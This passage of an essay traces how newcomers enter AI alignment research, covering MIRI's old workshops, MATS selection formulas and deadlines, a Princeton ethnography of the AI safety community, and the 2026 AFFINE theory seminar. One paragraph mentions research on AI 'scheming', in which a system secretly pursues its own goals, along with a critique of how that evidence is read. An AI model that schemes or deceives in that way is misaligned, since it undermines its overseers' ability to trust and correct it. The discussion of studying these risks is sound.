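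Other people on the rosters fit the same pattern. Jacob Hilton attended workshops on logic in 2013 and 2015, studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, and later took charge of the Alignment Research Center. Dylan Hadfield-Menell came to MIRI's first machine-learning workshop in 2016. When Filan (2021) interviewed him about assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must learn, he was about to become an assistant professor at MIT. However, he came from a machine-learning group and stayed in that field, so his is not a case of someone leaving agent foundations.

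Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski all attended the 2015 introductory workshops and were still working on agent foundations about five years later. Hubinger named all three when he described MIRI's work on the subject to the Future of Life Institute. They were also among the field's most productive researchers, so one would expect them to stay whether or not the field was locked in.

### A different subject, the same small world

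Many of the people who left agent foundations remained in a close community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share offices, funders, friends and partners. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism a little more credible.

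Some of the field's publishing habits go back to the older routes into it. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. MIRI's summer fellows had practised writing for forums instead. According to *Announcement*, the purpose of their 2019 writing day was to teach the skills for "forum participation as a research strategy". Posting on forums gave them fast and detailed feedback, but mostly from people who had read the same things.

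Personal acquaintance was also a source of trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to recruit someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This is a sensible way to save time, but it favours people who have already entered the field through a familiar channel.

Mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal parts, now attracts complaints very similar to those people made about agent foundations when it was fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, who attended a MIRI machine-learning workshop in 2017 and now directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". He attributes the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the funders associated with them. Language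 researchers complain that newcomers keep rediscovering already published methods.

Another group of researchers has criticized studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, much as in deceptive alignment. They compare these studies to attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when scientists who badly wanted a result read too much into what they saw. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously. If they are right, a tightly connected field can overinterpret experiments as easily as it can overvalue theorems.

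The article is journalism and relies more on interviews and examples than on any measure of how varied the field's ideas are. It also contains some evidence that research fashions can end. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from part of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

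## 2020–2026: General training programmes and new theory programmes

Neither AIRCS nor the MIRI Summer Fellows Program resumed after the pandemic. In the 2020s a typical newcomer took a general course on AI safety and then applied for a fellowship with a mentor, where agent foundations was only one of the subjects offered. Newcomers no longer needed to study logic to get a job in the field, but they could now finish both a course and a fellowship without learning why researchers had thought logic was important.

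The reading had changed almost completely since 2014, when Soares's guide for aspiring researchers at first listed no books on AI. By 2026, some supporters of theory were complaining that courses neglected it. Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher, commented on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a funding proposal for a new theory seminar. He said he had looked at various course curricula and found "an almost complete lack of material" on what he considers the core problems of alignment. Another supporter of theory said that some introductory programmes tried so hard to be empirical that they ended up training people to adapt language models for businesses.

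Bushnaq's comment is better evidence that theorists felt neglected than of how many hours any course spent on theory. He was endorsing an alternative to the existing programmes and admitted that he didn't know all of them. The core problems he referred to are also broader than agent foundations. For example, a course could leave out Löb's theorem and still explain how a system might learn the wrong goal.

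### MATS

The largest fellowship is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. In 2023 it described itself as mainly a programme for prosaic alignment, with theory as a hedge.

In the summer of 2025, MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to be mentors. About 2,200 people applied to be fellows in the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants. By comparison, MIRI's 2016 summer programme had 14 attendees.

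Applicants to MATS for 2026 could choose among empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure. The programme has since listed seven tracks, including biosecurity and founding new organizations. Theory is still one of them, but the list doesn't show how many people choose it.

Some fellows do work on the theory of agents. Foxabbott, Subramani and colleagues extended multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what each agent in a situation knows, chooses and wants. Their version also represents what agents believe about one another's beliefs and intentions, so it can describe people and AI systems that understand their situation differently. This work is about idealized agents, although it draws more on game theory than on MIRI's work on self-trust.

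### Who gets into the empirical track

In 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and then other automated reviews scored the rest. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors.

MATS bases half of an applicant's score for the empirical track on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Technical execution is half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics makes up 7% of the total. MATS leaves the research score unchanged if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen projects, but multiplies it by 0.85 if the experience is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant.

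Here is how that might work for two invented applicants, each marked out of 100:

| Component | Weight | Mathematician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 90 | 70 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 40 | 80 |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 50 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 7% | 100 | 60 |
| Soft skills | 15% | 70 | 70 |
| Total if all experience is directly relevant | | 74.8 | 72.1 |
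| Total if the mathematician's research is distant | | 56.8 | 72.1 |

The mathematician scores slightly higher until the multiplier cuts their research score from 90 to 54. The formula is a sensible way to choose people who will spend ten weeks running experiments, and MATS gives it only for the empirical track. But an undergraduate who wants a place on that track and knows roughly what MATS looks for has a strong reason to spend the preceding year training neural networks, whereas MIRI had once given similar students a strong reason to learn model theory.

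MATS doesn't require applicants to have worked on AI safety. It appears to ask them to show that they can do a certain kind of work, not to accept a particular view of the alignment problem. Selecting for skills can still narrow the range of views, since people tend to learn the skills for research they already believe in.

### Deadlines, jobs and the demand for researchers

Fellows at MATS have to show results quickly. MATS slides for one summer's programme give 19 July as the deadline for a two-page research plan with a timeline and intended output. Five weeks later, on 23 August, each fellow gave a five-minute talk on what they had done, the results and why the results mattered. A fellow who had spent those weeks discovering that the original question made no sense could say so, but would probably have been uncomfortable doing it.

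People who stay on face looser deadlines. Those slides describe an extension of up to four months, but MATS now funds extensions of 6 to 12 months and in recent cohorts has accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one. A newcomer who does well can therefore work on a problem for more than a year. The first summer still matters most, because MATS offers the extension to people who showed strong research potential during it.

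In 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey, and MATS analysed 106 of the responses by cohort. Calculated from its percentages, about 68 of these alumni had published something since the fellowship and about 35 had a paper at a leading conference. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that connections and validation mattered more is true only if the last three answers are added together. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

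MATS, like MIRI's workshops, gave people contacts and credentials as well as lessons. But MATS alumni have joined organizations as different as Anthropic and MIRI, so a fellow who fell out with one could look for work at another. In 2015, by contrast, MIRI was one of the few places that would pay someone to study logical uncertainty.

Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, distinguishes "iterators", who improve existing lines of research through repeated experiments, from "connectors", who link theory to new lines of research. In his slides for *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, a presentation of his priorities to a Japanese alignment organization, he ranks iterators above connectors even among the needs of independent research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he also advises applicants on what leading organizations want and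 which projects and skills will help them stand out.

Training the people employers want helps fellows find jobs, but employers' demand is a poor guide to what the field lacks. One critic of MATS imagined a field with 10,000 people working on interpretability and ten on agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and ready-made projects would be in interpretability, whichever subject was more valuable, so a programme that followed demand would keep the proportions the same. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a MATS post, thought all newcomers should be told that work within an existing paradigm is easier and better funded than theory, but is also "inevitably streetlighting", a reference to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

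The same reasoning would have applied to MIRI. In 2014 its guide sent readers to problems that MIRI's researchers could already state, supervise and pay for. A route into research can keep producing the same kind of specialist even if nobody disparages the alternatives.

### An outside study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, began studying the wider AI safety community in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. She had been meeting its members for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, where they seemed close-knit but outside the mainstream. Then the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, started giving the community large grants. Ahmed says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that her group began by looking at whom the fund supported.

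Their paper, published in 2024, treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They wanted to know how its social, intellectual and organizational habits sustain it, and they examined four places where this happens:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
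- prize competitions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography. It credits Ahmed and colleagues with identifying close networks, shared jargon and a reliance on trust and reputation, and pointing to the risk of a monoculture. It also notes that they set no minimum standards for good research, which its own proposed code is meant to supply.

The people Ahmed met had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some came from philosophy and physics. They read blogs and a small canon of books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. These books are mainly about why the future matters and what could go wrong, so a reader could be persuaded by all three without having an opinion on whether logical uncertainty is important.

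In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed recalls people in clothing with effective altruism logos who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Social lock-in would feel much like this to the people experiencing it. She also describes computer science professors who accepted money from the Future Fund to get out of teaching for a term. They thought of it as just another grant, which they could take without joining anything.

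Ahmed asked her co-authors what their work would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange in late 2022, but in 2024 she found the community bigger than ever. Because other donors remained, this shows only that the community didn't depend on its newest large donor, not that money was unimportant.

The study contains little about agent foundations in particular. Forums, forecasts, career advice and prizes were open to people from every branch of alignment, including those who thought MIRI was wrong. These shared institutions might help explain why somebody chose AI safety over climate research, but they can't by themselves explain a preference for decision theory over interpretability. In a companion project closer to that question, Ahmed's group was separately investigating the everyday work of people in alignment, according to Princeton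 CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose editors sought papers that were struggling to find a publisher. Contributors reviewed one another's work. One editor said earlier reviewers had often objected that such papers were too negative about the community or generalized too much about it, which he took as a sign that computing journals discourage criticism. But some of the objections may have been fair, and friendly reviewers were unlikely to press them. This matters more for the paper's interpretation than for its description of the forums and prizes, which anyone can check.

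### The 2023 argument about whom to recruit

While the general programmes grew, supporters of agent foundations discussed how to attract people to their own field. Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) published a written conversation on the subject, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*. They used "agent foundations" to mean any conceptual or formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, which is broader than MIRI's work on logic and decision theory. They agreed at the outset to assume that the research was valuable and to discuss how to strengthen it.

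Matt MacDermott argued for more work on agent foundations because most stories about misaligned AI involve agents pursuing goals people don't want, and existing theories of agency don't help much to understand or prevent this. He thought better theories were possible mainly because few people had tried to develop them, so the lack of success so far was only weak evidence that it couldn't be done. He wanted many people with different expertise to try, in the hope that a small fraction would find something fundamental.

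Senior academics were unlikely to apply to a training programme, however, so MacDermott proposed what he called "reverse MATS". A junior person who knew the alignment literature would work as a research assistant to an established expert in a field such as information theory or complex systems, and together they would look for a connection between the two fields.

The junior partner could be more useful than this suggests, because people who read alignment forums know that a system doesn't necessarily adopt whatever its trainers reward as its goal. A busy professor reasoning from first principles might miss this and base a research programme on the mistake. But MacDermott knew of no good introduction that would give a professor a common-sense reason to begin, and he expected that approaching a stranger uninvited would be difficult. He thought the best candidates were people who already had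 some interest in alignment or had friends who worked on it.

Nora Ammann liked the direction but doubted that juniors should be central to it. She preferred workshops, conferences and other places where experts could see how their knowledge applied. She had also watched people become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" without connecting them to the risks from AI. She said some questions about agents bear on alignment more than others, so the practical problem needs to clearly guide the search.

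MacDermott agreed, and wondered whether agency was the right place to start. It might be better to explain the basic problems of alignment to newcomers and let them decide whether a theory of agents was a good way to attack them. Many LessWrong readers had met the subject in almost the reverse order. Starting with the problems would also make it easier for newcomers to drop a theory of agents that isn't helping, because people recruited by a beautiful puzzle may not notice when it stops being useful for alignment.

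Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued that academics respond to ideas more than to money, and want problems that are interesting, tractable and suited to methods they already know. He raised MacDermott's suggestion of an agent foundations course like those of BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory AI safety courses. The course would aim to show academics that the subject had intellectual substance. He compared it with Euclid's geometry, which had few direct uses but inspired Newton and Kant by showing what theoretical progress looks like.

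He wanted recruits who were seriously committed to alignment, believed that it needs theory as well as experiments, and accepted the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat cleverly designed ones. The second criterion is very close to the agent-foundations framing, so choosing people by it would be intake filtering. The third would have excluded some of the field's early enthusiasts. Neither Gietelink Oldenziel nor Ammann was trying to recreate the MIRI of 2014. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted researchers who took language models seriously, and Ammann hoped for close contact between theorists and people who test or take apart real AI systems.

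In a comment on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, said he was disappointed that the participants had discussed how to run mentorships and structure grants while nobody looked at the technical problems. He argued that field-building depends on whether those problems are important and tractable, even when a field has no settled paradigm. He said a paradigm emerges when researchers with many viewpoints develop a sense of which problems matter and keep trying approaches until one of them solves several.

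The participants had openly set that question aside, and people may reasonably discuss recruitment, but Kwa's objection is hard to avoid in practice. Whether to approach a biologist or a logician depends on what researchers want to find out, and if they can't name an important problem their field has solved, they will have trouble telling either one what success would look like. Telling newcomers mainly that the field is promising and has few people in it gives them a reason to join that would apply equally well to a bad idea.

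### PIBBSS and Vanessa Kosoy's mentorship

Ammann co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which was already trying something like what she described. Its fellowship pairs researchers who study intelligence in other settings, such as living things and societies, with people in alignment. These researchers already have a profession they can return to, and they bring concepts that didn't come from LessWrong.

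PIBBSS also became a way into older kinds of theory. Mateusz Bagiński studied cognitive science, worked as a programmer and volunteered on alignment projects before deciding that agent foundations was the most important and neglected subject that suited him. In 2024 he became a PIBBSS fellow, mentored by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had taken part in MIRI's first summer fellowship and spent about seven years at MIRI.

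Vanessa Kosoy, who once helped run the MIRIx group in Tel Aviv, has mentored newcomers, including through MATS. Her learning-theoretic agenda uses the mathematics of machine learning to study how an agent could learn and act well in a world more complicated than itself. Her students would still need a lot of mathematics, but they could study agents and learning together. One mentor can supervise only a few people, so few newcomers could take this route.

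### AFFINE's month in a Czech chateau

In 2026 Bagiński and several colleagues started AFFINE, a residential seminar for newcomers to the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They planned it partly in response to MATS and similar programmes. They thought the field's concepts of minds, goals and values were not good enough even to state the alignment problem properly, so a newcomer who had to produce results within a few months would have to borrow an existing framework before finding out whether it fitted.

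AFFINE's organizers had a second argument. AI systems were becoming very good at coding, technical mathematics and other work with easily checked answers, but the organizers expected AI to remain worse at finding the right question. The organizers also thought people would struggle to judge an AI system's answers to problems they couldn't tackle themselves. If so, it made sense to teach people to find the right question. The argument is weaker for anyone who expects AI to catch up at this too.

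The organizers wanted at least $179,520 for the month-long seminar, or about $6,000 for each of the eventual 30 participants. Another $60,000 would let them start a year-long fellowship, and funding the fellowship in full would bring the total to about $1.6 million. They expected no promising research even after a year, though they said any would be a very welcome surprise. By mid-February a private donor had agreed to pay for the seminar.

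#### Admissions

The proposal said participants should be highly skilled in something technical (broadly defined to include finance and science communication), be the kind of people who would care about saving the world if they thought extinction was likely, and be decent team players. They did not need to know anything about AI safety, and in the AFFINE call for applications the organizers said they were particularly interested in people who had not yet studied it in depth. Applicants filled in a form and had an interview.

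This filtered applicants by their existing beliefs less than MIRI's 2019 application, which asked them to explain embedded agency. But the call also said that most of the AI safety community was neglecting the central problem, and people who found that claim annoying probably didn't apply.

Richard Ngo welcomed the plan but disliked most of the criteria. He thought a preference for team players could exclude some of the best scientists, and that selecting for a desire to save the world would mainly bring in people with the motives of effective altruists, which he believed made them worse at open-ended theory. He would rather participants left thinking alignment was interesting than thinking it was hard. One of the organizers, plex, replied that they wanted to exclude only people who made good conversation impossible. He defended the criterion about saving the world because he thought the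 right atmosphere required nearly everyone to take the threat seriously, whether out of altruism or concern for their friends.

Living arrangements also limited who could attend. A parent of three young children offered to move the family near Prague for a month and attend during working hours, but couldn't live at the venue. AFFINE was open to shorter stays, and to remote participation for exceptional applicants. Later, after an influx of applications, Bagiński and Roberts announced a remote version in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*.

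#### Teaching one another

The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May in Hostačov, in the Czech countryside. Each week had four days of planned talks and workshops and two days for sessions that participants organized themselves. Abram Demski spoke by video link on the different forms of Goodhart's law.

AFFINE's organizers thought there were too few good mentors for every participant to have one, and that following a mentor discouraged independence. They asked participants to choose a topic, study it until they understood why it mattered, and teach it to someone else. An app listed reading material and showed who was willing to explain what. According to *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), participants learned mostly from one another, usually around a whiteboard.

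Johannes Mayer had warned about this part of the plan in the comments on the proposal. When he tried to teach alignment research, his students avoided the hard problems by working on tractable side issues, reading the Sequences or studying mathematics. He said that linear algebra may be difficult, but the path is clear. He thought AFFINE hadn't explained how it would teach people to keep working on a problem when there was no obvious next step. Bagiński replied that people first had to learn what others had already tried and why it failed. They could learn the harder skills during the year-long fellowship, though he didn't expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer and Ngo both later served as mentors for the seminar.

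The organizers soon found that telling participants they wouldn't be judged on output didn't work. Participants assumed there was a hidden standard and tried to meet it. Halfway through the month, the organizers called a compulsory meeting and told everybody to stop, because they were focusing far too much on producing something presentable. The organizers said participants were there for ambitious theory, "not for anything empirical", and not for anything they could make much progress on in a month.

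AFFINE considers this the intervention that worked, citing how many whiteboards people filled and refilled. But it also told participants what the organizers wanted, which some had been trying to guess. Those participants might have filled whiteboards with theory because they felt free to think, or because they now knew what was expected. One attendee was delighted by the intervention and had never heard of organizers doing this elsewhere.

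Some AFFINE participants planned to work in policy or public communication. The organizers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, then decided it was an advantage, because these participants reported that AFFINE had been much more useful to them than governance events. The organizers now intend to recruit some such participants deliberately.

#### The ratings

A month later, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity, and 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. The organizers called their numbers "really good" but also wrote that the numbers don't matter.

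Participants who have just spent a free month in a chateau with thirty like-minded people are likely to be grateful, which may inflate their ratings. Their figure for the long-term effect on productivity is a forecast, because nobody can observe such an effect after four weeks. The ratings also don't show whether the participants' new understanding is correct, since a seminar that persuaded them of something false could have scored just as well. Contact with seven people is more solid evidence, at least that a network formed.

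AFFINE's mentors included several people from MIRI's older channels, among them Demski, Kosoy and Linda Linsefors. AFFINE also took some of its vocabulary from MIRI. Its organizers want to improve how their app matches people for "transmitting/receiving", the roles that MIRI's Field Guide recommended for research conversations.

They also want to run the seminar again. This could be as early as the end of 2026 according to the retrospective, or in January according to a later funding request from AFFINE. The core team asked for two months' pay at minimum wage to prepare the seminar, study MIRI's workshops for ideas and continue talks with PIBBSS about working together. The long fellowship was still only a plan, although Benson-Tilsen had advised donors to fund the year as well as the month because he thought much of what people learned in four weeks could go to waste without longer support.

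### Do incentives now hold newcomers in empirical work?

AFFINE's central complaint is that money, status and short programmes push newcomers, including some who could have done foundational work, towards problems where they can show progress quickly. The same suspicion was earlier raised about MIRI's channels, and it should be judged the same way when applied to the programmes that followed them. The popularity of experiments isn't enough to prove it.

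Sandy Tanwisuth, who had worked with several organizations in the field, wrote that pressure to produce measurable results had reduced the amount and quality of work they could do, and wanted a separate route for exploratory research. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* describes a milder form of this pressure, in which people ask theorists what experiments they plan to run and sometimes imply that a field without experiments must be detached from reality. These conversations leave both sides dissatisfied. MATS's timetable and scoring would also reward a neat experiment over a month spent confused about a problem.

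However, short deadlines favour any subject with a framework that newcomers can pick up and use, such as provability logic ten years ago or language models now, whether or not it involves experiments. Participants in MIRI's workshops proved theorems within weeks, and its summer fellows could write about decision theory in a day. AFFINE's complaint therefore also applies to much of classic agent foundations. AFFINE's organizers might accept that, since they want people to question frameworks and not just prove theorems within one.

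The evidence on funding is mixed. A donor paid for a seminar by a new organization that promised no results, so at least one donor was willing to fund illegible work. By the summer, the same organizers had not secured funding for the year-long fellowship. Funders may want quick results, or they may have been waiting to see what the first month would achieve because the organization had no track record.

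It also isn't clear that anyone is stuck. MATS has made its extensions longer. Paul Rapoport, one of AFFINE's supporters, had taken part in both MATS and PIBBSS, and AFFINE recruited for its first seminar without difficulty. Machine-learning skills are in demand outside AI safety, so a disillusioned empirical researcher should find it easier to leave than a specialist in Löb's theorem would. Moving into theory may be harder than moving into industry, because there are fewer paid jobs in theory.

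Many newcomers may prefer experiments, and for good reasons. In 2014 nobody could examine a system that wrote fluent essays or planned a task. A student who chooses to study such systems now may have considered the alternatives and decided that studying these systems provides the most evidence.

MATS could find out whether its process turns people away from theory, because it asks applicants at the first stage which tracks interest them. If, for example, 14% of applicants put theory first but only 5% of fellows ended up doing it, that would suggest that something in the process was turning people away. Equal shares would suggest that they had never wanted to do theory. A fall wouldn't prove that funders or deadlines were to blame, because there might be only a handful of people able to supervise theory, and each can take only a few of the fellows who will become the next decade's supervisors.
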